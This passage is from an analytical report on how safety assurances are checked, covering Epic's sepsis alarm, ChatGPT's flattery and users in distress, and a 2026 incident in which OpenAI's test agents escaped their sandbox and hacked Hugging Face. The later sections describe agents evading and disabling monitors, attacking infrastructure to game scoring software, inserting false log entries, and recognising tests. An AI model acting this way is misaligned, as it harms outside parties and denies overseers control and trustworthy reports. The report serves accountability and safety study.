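| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

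The figures in the last column are much worse than those in the column before it because the software scores each patient every 15 minutes, and every score above the threshold counts as an alert. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises most studies of such models for not validating them comprehensively, and the table shows how much the results for the same alarm can differ depending on whether researchers count patients or individual scores.

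In Michigan a flagged patient had only a 13% chance of sepsis, almost the same as in 2021. But the new model caught 60% of cases instead of 33%, and sepsis was rarer under the new study's definition. An alert now multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 3.5, up from 1.9. The thresholds also varied widely, and Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37.

The new model seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among patients the model correctly flagged, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted.

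But the researchers could count a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody treated are missing from the data, and they are the ones who most need an alarm. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. In Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria during that period, and the researchers excluded them. Including them lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%, although no alarm could have given those early patients much warning.

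*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and Tasi, 2026) found that the new model's accuracy and warning time still varied considerably with the definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues used Sepsis-3, the definition Epic had trained the model on, which may have favoured it. They also did not measure whether the model's alerts save lives.

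Hospitals have been slow to act on the evidence. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the old model in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one.

### What US rules require developers to disclose

When the first model spread, hospitals had no federally required label for it. In 2023 the US health department adopted transparency requirements for predictive tools in certified medical record software, which more than 96% of hospitals use, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. From January 2025, developers had to manage each tool's risks and give users 31 pieces of information about it, including its funding, training data, known risks, validation and performance.

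The department removed both requirements in October 2026 through *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule from its health technology office, ONC. Developers still have to comply until the change takes effect on 28 December 2026.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the office's reasons for removing the labels: clinicians rarely opened them, compliance costs discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. Most public comments opposed the removal, and some argued that the labels were mainly for the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. Epic's case supports that argument. A nurse in the middle of a shift has no time to read how a company defined sepsis, but a purchasing committee could have noticed the billing codes and asked for a local test.

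The labels alone would not have prevented the problem, because Epic could have truthfully printed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 and the requirements did not include independent testing. Without the labels, hospitals will have to ask for the same information in their contracts. Many decision-support tools also fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. Local testing would help more, since it revealed the faults in the first model, but Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis alarms without it.

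## ChatGPT, flattery and users in distress

Outsiders cannot check ChatGPT the way researchers checked Epic's sepsis alarm, because its developer, OpenAI, holds the conversations. Even OpenAI cannot easily find out what happens to users afterwards. In April 2025 it released a version that flattered people, after tests that were unlikely to detect flattery. That October its chief executive announced that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems linked to ChatGPT. Outside tests suggest that newer versions respond better to users in distress, but long conversations still weaken their safeguards.

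### The April 2025 update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It praised users too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. A second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how this happened. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal could reward agreement. OpenAI believes that it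 combined with other changes to weaken the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI checked the model in four ways before the launch:

| Check | Result | Would flattery have lowered the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | Probably not, since none specifically tracked flattery |
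| Safety tests | Did not block the launch | Probably not, since they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model | No, and it might have raised the score |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that the model was "slightly off" | Yes, if the testers noticed it |

The experts did not explicitly report flattery, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh their concerns, which it regarded as subjective, against good results on everything it had measured. It launched the model because the users in the trial liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

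The company withdrew the update quickly. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' impressions. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

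### Why the user trial was misleading

The trial measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. Suppose OpenAI was 90% sure that an update was balanced rather than flattering, and that 60% of balanced updates and 80% of flattering ones do well in a user trial. After a good result, by Bayes' rule, its confidence should be 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.08), or about 87%. These pass rates are invented, but if flattery makes success more likely, a successful trial should make the company slightly less confident that the model is balanced.

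The trial also used thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just added to the training. A model trained on those ratings was likely to score well on them, so the trial was not an independent check on the training.

This was a case of probative blindness about a risk OpenAI already knew of. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the launch tests did not include that work. Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, argued in a *New York Times* essay that a test for sycophancy would have cost less than $10 in computing power, according to *Moral hazard*, DT Next's shortened reprint. Nothing in OpenAI's two accounts suggests that managers knew the update was flattering when they released it. They look overconfident rather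 than deceptive, and OpenAI published an unusually detailed explanation within a week of withdrawing the update.

### Long conversations and the Raine lawsuit

Four months later, in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged a more serious weakness. It said that ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but give an answer that broke its safety rules many messages later. The company also admitted that its filters sometimes let harmful content through because they rated it as less serious than it was.

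The admission affects how to judge earlier tests, because a model can pass a test of short exchanges and still fail a person who talks to it for hours. OpenAI said it had learned about the weakness "over time" but gave no date, so outsiders cannot tell which of its earlier assurances it made when it already knew about the problem.

On the same day, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from confiding in his parents. They argue that OpenAI was negligent and that its product was unsafe for vulnerable users.

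Many other families have since sued. By December 2026 there were 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one, a Lebanese father alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to kill himself. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three further suits in October. Two days earlier, eight states had filed their own complaints. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of the states' accusations echo those that Meta had settled in August, and that the complaints share long identical passages. An accusation that eight states make in the same words should therefore not count as eight independent findings.

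The Raine case was still unresolved in late 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Chat logs can show what ChatGPT wrote, but a court must also decide whether its answers contributed to a death and whether OpenAI should have prevented those answers.

### How many people OpenAI's figures describe

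On 14 October 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now safely relax restrictions in most cases (quoted in *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI*, Tom's Guide). He offered little evidence for this at the time. He also announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations.

The company published figures 13 days later in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, which The Decoder used to convert the percentages into people:

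| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the numbers cannot be added together. They also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because people who are already suicidal may turn to it for help.

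The estimates are uncertain because the signs are rare. OpenAI warned that its detection system has to allow some false alarms to find a useful share of real cases. A detector that wrongly flagged just one user in 1,000 would produce 800,000 false alarms a week, more than the estimate for psychosis and mania. The company said its figures might change significantly as its methods improved.

### How OpenAI measured the improvement

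OpenAI's main claim was that an update on 3 October had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80% compared with the version of GPT-5 it had released on 15 August. That range came from its own estimates of real ChatGPT traffic. It also ran an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. Separately, psychiatrists and psychologists from its network of clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses and compared the new model with GPT-4o.

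| Area | Reduction in real traffic | Failures in the automated test | Reduction found by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | From 73% to 8% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | From 23% to 9% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | From 50% to 3% | 42% |

The clinicians also found improvements, but smaller ones. Their figures are not directly comparable with the others, because they used an older model as the baseline and reviewed deliberately difficult cases. But the older baseline should have made the improvement look larger. In August OpenAI had said that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If the October update removed 65% of the remaining poor responses, the total reduction from GPT-4o would be about 74% (1 − 0.75 × 0.35), nearly twice what the clinicians found for psychosis and mania.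 The difficulty of their cases may explain the gap, but OpenAI used the larger figures in its headline claim.

The clinicians also agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of responses. Two people judging each response by coin toss would agree 50% of the time. Better software cannot remove all of the uncertainty, because part of it is about what a good response is.

The automated test probably exaggerated the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that language models graded the responses and that the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. If two equally good models each fail a random 10% of prompts, a test made only from the first model's failures would score the first at 0% and the second at about 90%. Real models tend to fail on some of the same prompts, so the effect is usually smaller, but it makes a new model look better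 even when it isn't.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large this effect can be. The researchers collected conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, and selected passages in which the chatbot had behaved badly. In the original passages, 86% of the scored replies were delusional, for example because they endorsed a user's false belief. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, the rate was 50%, although GPT-4o had written most of the original replies. Differences between the test and the real ChatGPT may explain part of the fall, but the researchers had expected a fall simply because they had selected harmful conversations.

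OpenAI also used the same written guides to train the model and to test it. A model trained this way can learn to score well by following the guides even when that does not help the user, much as Epic's first sepsis alarm could score well by recognising cases that doctors had already suspected.

The figures also leave out how often responses still go wrong in real use. A 65% reduction could mean that bad responses fell from 10% to 3.5% of the total, or from 1% to 0.35%. If 1.2 million people have a conversation about suicide in a given week and 3.5% of those conversations go badly, 42,000 people are still affected. AECL likewise told hospitals how much safer the Therac-25 had become without disclosing the remaining risk.

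Altman's statement was therefore true if "mitigate" means "reduce". It was not justified as an assurance that the remaining risk was low enough to relax restrictions, because OpenAI did not publish how large that risk was or what level it considered acceptable.

### Adler's request for proof over time

Adler's essay appeared the day after OpenAI published its figures, according to Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University. Adler had spent four years at OpenAI and believed it wanted its products to be safe, but he no longer thought its word was enough. In a passage quoted by Deepfake Watch, he objected that the company had published the prevalence of suicidal planning and psychosis "without comparison to rates from the past few months". He wanted regular public reports, perhaps every quarter, and mentioned those that YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other harms.

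OpenAI had compared its models' responses with those of earlier versions, so Adler's objection applies mainly to how many users were in distress. A trend in that number would be useful but hard to interpret. The share of users showing signs of psychosis could rise because ChatGPT was making people ill, or because more people who were already ill had started using it. A company can also report regularly on the wrong thing, as Meta did when it counted views of harmful content instead of harmed teenagers. A better report would track both the number of distressed users and the share who received poor responses, using the same method each time. OpenAI warned that its methods would change and that later figures might not be comparable, but it could address this by using both the old and new methods for a while.

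OpenAI does not appear to have replied to Adler directly. Its closest response was to add tests of emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety review before launches, which it confirmed when it released GPT-5.1. The scores it publishes for each new model let outsiders track performance on the company's own tests, but they are not the record of real use that Adler asked for.

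### What outside tests found in 2026

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study, tested ChatGPT through both the website that ordinary people use and the programming interface that most researchers use. Another language model played a user with conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscientific ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, and research assistants graded every response. On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, counting both frequency and severity. But GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per turn, more often than it challenged them.

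Kirgis and colleagues also compared their results with an earlier test of GPT-5 through the programming interface. In mid-August 2025 the model had shown roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour, and by early October the ratio had reversed. They treat this as a warning that test results can quickly go out of date. The timing fits OpenAI's update of 3 October, so the reversal may be independent evidence that the update made a large difference. The study was small, the users were simulated, and the two human graders agreed only moderately.

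Moore and colleagues found a similar improvement using real users' conversations. GPT-5.4, a later model, gave delusional replies 15.6% of the time, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o. It discouraged harm in 63% of the replies they scored for this, while the chatbots in the original conversations did so in 25%. OpenAI and Google helped fund the work, and one of OpenAI's models graded the replies. The conversations came from 18 users, too few to represent everyone. The passages were unusually difficult, so these rates are much higher than in everyday use.

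The results for long conversations are less reassuring. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to their test conversations, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The two tests used different conversations and definitions of failure, so this does not prove OpenAI's figure false, but it shows that a reader could not rely on 95% as a general measure of safety in long conversations.

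On 14 May 2026, OpenAI announced in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* that safe responses had improved by 50% in long conversations involving suicide and self-harm. If OpenAI meant that safe responses became one and a half times as common, they made up at most two-thirds of responses before the change, so the new test must have been much harder than the one behind the 95% figure. If it meant that the number of failures had halved, both claims could describe the same test. OpenAI published only the percentage change, so readers cannot tell which it meant. The update also let ChatGPT keep short notes on warning signs from earlier conversations, which addresses a gap the company had acknowledged in August 2025.

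These studies support OpenAI's claim that its models improved, and the improvements over GPT-4o were large. They cannot confirm the 65% to 80% reduction, because only OpenAI can measure responses across real traffic.

The company's figures do not separately report what a chatbot does when a suicidal user refuses help. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, running 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. The simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts, then turned down each suggestion to seek outside help, up to ten times.

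All 17 chatbots recommended outside help at the start, in 99.7% of cases in the first reply, so a test that stopped there would have scored them nearly the same. They differed widely in how long they persisted when users refused. On average, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending help through only 0.01 refusals, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one gave up sooner. The largest declines were in OpenAI's two pairs, where persistence fell by about half.

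A chatbot that stops recommending help sooner is not necessarily worse. Nobody has established how often a chatbot should repeat this advice, and a person who keeps hearing about a hotline may leave. The Claude models rarely repeated the recommendation but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply, while Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating it and rarely asked about safety once the user changed the subject. Only 2% of the replies that urged people to get help asked what was stopping them. The researchers used the programming interface without the extra instructions and safety features that consumer apps may have, so the ChatGPT app might behave differently.

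## AI laboratories, test agents that broke out and written safety frameworks

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. The test measured how well models could attack software, and OpenAI had designed it so that the agents could not reach the internet or each other. OpenAI ran the test environment and kept the logs, so it could monitor these agents much more closely than it can monitor ChatGPT's users. Its staff had already seen agents cross the test's boundaries.

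### What OpenAI had said about monitoring and isolation

In March 2026 an OpenAI employee described some of the company's internal safeguards in a post, *How we monitor internal coding agents*. OpenAI was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers or users want. Another model reviewed each agent's inputs, actions and written reasoning, and people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The monitor had caught agents disguising commands to evade monitoring, but OpenAI had found no real cases of sabotage or scheming.

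One reader asked how OpenAI knew the monitor would catch an agent trying to evade it. OpenAI's evidence was that the monitor had flagged every case employees reported independently, plus some others, which the reader called a low bar. An OpenAI employee answered that current models tended to reveal their plans in their reasoning, and that testing the monitor against deliberate evasion was a high priority. OpenAI therefore knew how much traffic the monitor covered, but much less about how often it would miss an agent trying to evade it.

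The 99.9% figure also applied only to coding agents. OpenAI's monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests in July, and the post never said that they did. But those tests needed monitoring at least as much as everyday coding did, because they involved some of the company's most capable models with their usual restrictions on hacking reduced.

OpenAI ran the tests in a sandbox, a virtual computer meant to be cut off from other systems. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in on 21 July, it still described the test environment as "highly isolated". In August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) said that the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but that the agents had exploited flaws nobody knew about. This is a reasonable defence of the original design, but it does not explain why the tests continued after agents had already got out.

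### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI also published a technical report in August, which shows what its staff noticed and how they responded:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents were reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert did not learn how important this was |
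| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of a software service in the research environment | OpenAI shut the service down, blocked the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
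| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

By 7 July OpenAI no longer had good grounds to rely on the sandbox. Agents had reached the internet in May and taken over part of the research environment by early July, and these near misses were much better evidence about the sandbox than any earlier test. Staff repaired the routes they had found, but they had not established that the agents had no others, and within a day the agents were online again.

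The record suggests overconfidence and poor communication more than deception, because people who knew about the message board did not convey its significance to those deciding whether to continue. OpenAI's early public statements were still incomplete, and its July announcement credited its security team with discovering the activity internally but left out the earlier alerts. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) highlighted the company's admission that it did not know about the attack on Hugging Face while its agents were carrying it out.

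On 28 July OpenAI said it had identified no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. But on 19 July agents had gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers, and staff had begun responding within hours. OpenAI may have meant that no other outside company had suffered as badly, but readers could not tell that from the wording.

### METR's inquiry

OpenAI let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

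About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had started with a task that had no valid solution. They could already produce the required answer, but they had read that the scoring software would also check how they had found it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

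METR's investigation improved as OpenAI gave it more access. METR first had two days and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR could learn little from such a sample about agents that saw the board but did not take part. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them a much fuller set, and they revised the report substantially as a result.

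METR is frank about the remaining weaknesses:

- OpenAI set the dates, and most of the inquiry covered one week. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its planned repairs was out of scope.
- The investigators could not run the internal model that did most of the hacking.
- They could not read such long transcripts themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.
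- About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had inserted. All those that METR found were small experiments, but it could not rule out more subtle ones.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it.

METR also took no payment, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its editing decisions were influenced by a wish to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. In a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the NTSB has after a transport accident, with a law to compel it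 if necessary.

That criticism is too harsh about the findings, because OpenAI had little to gain from the news that 700 of its agents had joined an attack, and METR explained how it reached its numbers. The criticism is more persuasive about how the inquiry can be used. METR investigated what the agents did, so its report cannot support a claim that OpenAI's safeguards are now adequate.

### OpenAI's repairs and later disclosures

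OpenAI's explanation matches METR's on the impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved any of 198 tasks in the 898-task test (22%), but those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task seems broken.

It also argued that its existing safeguards would have worked if it had switched them on. It said the monitoring system it was using by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, and that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this test "can drop over 100x" with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in normal use.

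Both claims need caution. OpenAI checked the monitor against an attack it had already studied, much as Uber checked its revised software against the Tempe crash. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and in June they had investigated one and let the test run. The hundredfold reduction, like AECL's figure for the Therac-25, does not show how much risk remains.

One of OpenAI's new rules addresses the June mistake more directly. After the most serious kind of alert, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, the activity continued unless somebody found a reason to stop it. OpenAI also now requires monitoring for all training and tests that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it put its largest planned training run on hold.

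In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. A month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. These reports are evidence of OpenAI's openness, but they weaken the March assurance, because a monitor that covers 99.9% of traffic gives much less protection if the agents can disable it.

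### Anthropic, California and the European Commission

OpenAI and Anthropic have both had this problem. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed that one of its recent models had gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the investigation.

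On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged practices. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026) and described it as one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

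OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. This reply may help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors. But if every laboratory knew that agents might behave this way, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

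The European Commission's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Euronews described this as the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the law applies, and that some think an exemption for research covers the labs' tests.

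In December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Formal cases could open that month or in January, and fines could reach 3% of a company's worldwide yearly sales. Faisal (2026) notes in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that neither company had commented publicly on the planned cases.

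### How a safety framework produces an assurance

Large AI companies now publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards that each dangerous capability requires. A company first tests what a model can do, for example how well it can attack computer networks. If the result reaches a threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it releases the model or continues developing it. It then checks the safeguards and, if they seem good enough, declares the remaining risk acceptable.

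OpenAI's framework has two such thresholds, High and Critical. In a preview of its *GPT-5.6 system card*, published before the break-in, OpenAI treated the models as High for cybersecurity but below Critical. It said it had put safeguards in place to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks", and repeated this in the later version.

That conclusion holds only if the test brings out everything the model can do, the threshold is low enough, and the safeguards work against people or agents trying to defeat them. "Sufficiently" also has to be defined by stating how much risk is acceptable. A careful test of the model's abilities does not show that the threshold is low enough or that the safeguards work, and it does not define acceptable risk.

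According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, safety experts thought the break-in showed that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but the internal model carried out most of the attack, so the break-in is weak evidence that OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 wrongly. It also did not test the safeguards in OpenAI's products, because the company had left them off. It did show that a model can cause harm before it is released, which assurances about released products do not cover.

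### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A framework that combined the best existing practice for each criterion would score 54%.

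| Area | Median score | Score using the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding possible risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing and monitoring risks | 21% | 54% |
| Deciding and overseeing | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in oversight, which companies could improve without new science. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and most did not mention an executive responsible for risk. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often using words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Many also promised only that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, so an outsider cannot easily show that a company has broken its promise.

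Plans for handling a loss of control over a model were especially weak, and most companies scored near zero on looking for risks they had not already named. Both gaps are relevant to the July break-in, which began when agents communicated in a way OpenAI had not planned for.

A company with a low score may still be safe. Stelling and colleagues assessed documents, and a company could do more or less than it had written down. They checked whether commitments were present, not how well they would work. The scoring also involved judgement, and the criteria came from an earlier proposal led by one of the study's authors. Other researchers might weigh them differently. A high score does not rule out incidents either. Anthropic scored highest, yet it disclosed that one of its models had entered other organisations' systems.

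California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large AI developer violates its own safety framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague. Minimum standards for what a framework must contain would reduce that problem.

### When OpenAI and an outside tester agreed

Outside testing can also support an AI company's own rating. OpenAI rated two later models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical for cybersecurity. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Both models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. This typically cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's rating.

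This was a good test because it separated stronger models from weaker ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated below Critical, never succeeded. The network was well protected and had no planted way in. But nobody was defending it during the attack, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. A real company with an alert security team might be harder to break into.

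The institute switched off the models' safeguards, so it confirmed that the models were dangerous but didn't show that OpenAI could control them. A few successes are enough to show that a model can take over a network, but to show that safeguards will stop every serious misuse, a company has to rule out methods that nobody has tried yet.

The company's incentives are different too. A Critical rating brings stricter safeguards, delays and attention from regulators, so OpenAI had reasons to avoid giving it. A company's statement is generally more credible when it goes against the company's interests, though a reputation for powerful models can also attract customers and investors. The institute's agreement matters more than OpenAI's motives, but the institute had no comparable result to report on whether the safeguards would hold.

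### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may detect that it is being tested from the test's wording or an unrealistic setting. If it behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, its results will make it look safer than it is. Drugs do not change their behaviour in response to being tested, and cars do so only if manufacturers design them to.

This is already a practical concern. In November 2026 the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Neither finding shows that the model behaves well to deceive its testers, but the agents in July had read the test's published description and code and adjusted their actions to what they thought the scoring software would check.

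Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if unsafe models can recognise the test. Suppose again that someone is 80% sure a model is safe, and that safe models pass 95% of the time. Unsafe models pass 10% of the time when they don't recognise the test, but also 95% of the time when they do.

| How often unsafe models recognise the test | How often they pass | Belief that the model is safe after a pass |
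|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 97% |
| Half the time | 52.5% | 88% |
| 90% of the time | 86.5% | 81% |
| Always | 95% | 80% |

The test is the same in every row. A company may therefore reuse a test that worked well on last year's model without noticing that it is now nearly worthless.

Whether a model knows it is being tested matters much less when it demonstrates an ability, because it cannot take over a network that is beyond its abilities. The UK institute's result would stand even if both models had known about the test from the beginning. Awareness of the test is a much bigger problem for claims that a model lacks an ability, because the model may be hiding it, and for claims that it would not misuse one.

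Companies can reduce the problem by making tests resemble ordinary work and, as Kaur recommends, by trying the tests on a model known to misbehave. They can also monitor what models do in real use, where nothing is staged, but this depends on monitors that agents cannot evade or switch off, and OpenAI has reported problems with both.

### Who should check

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors with access to confidential information check AI companies' safety claims. They define four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the second, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the whole organisation. At the highest, auditors could rule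 out serious deception by the company.

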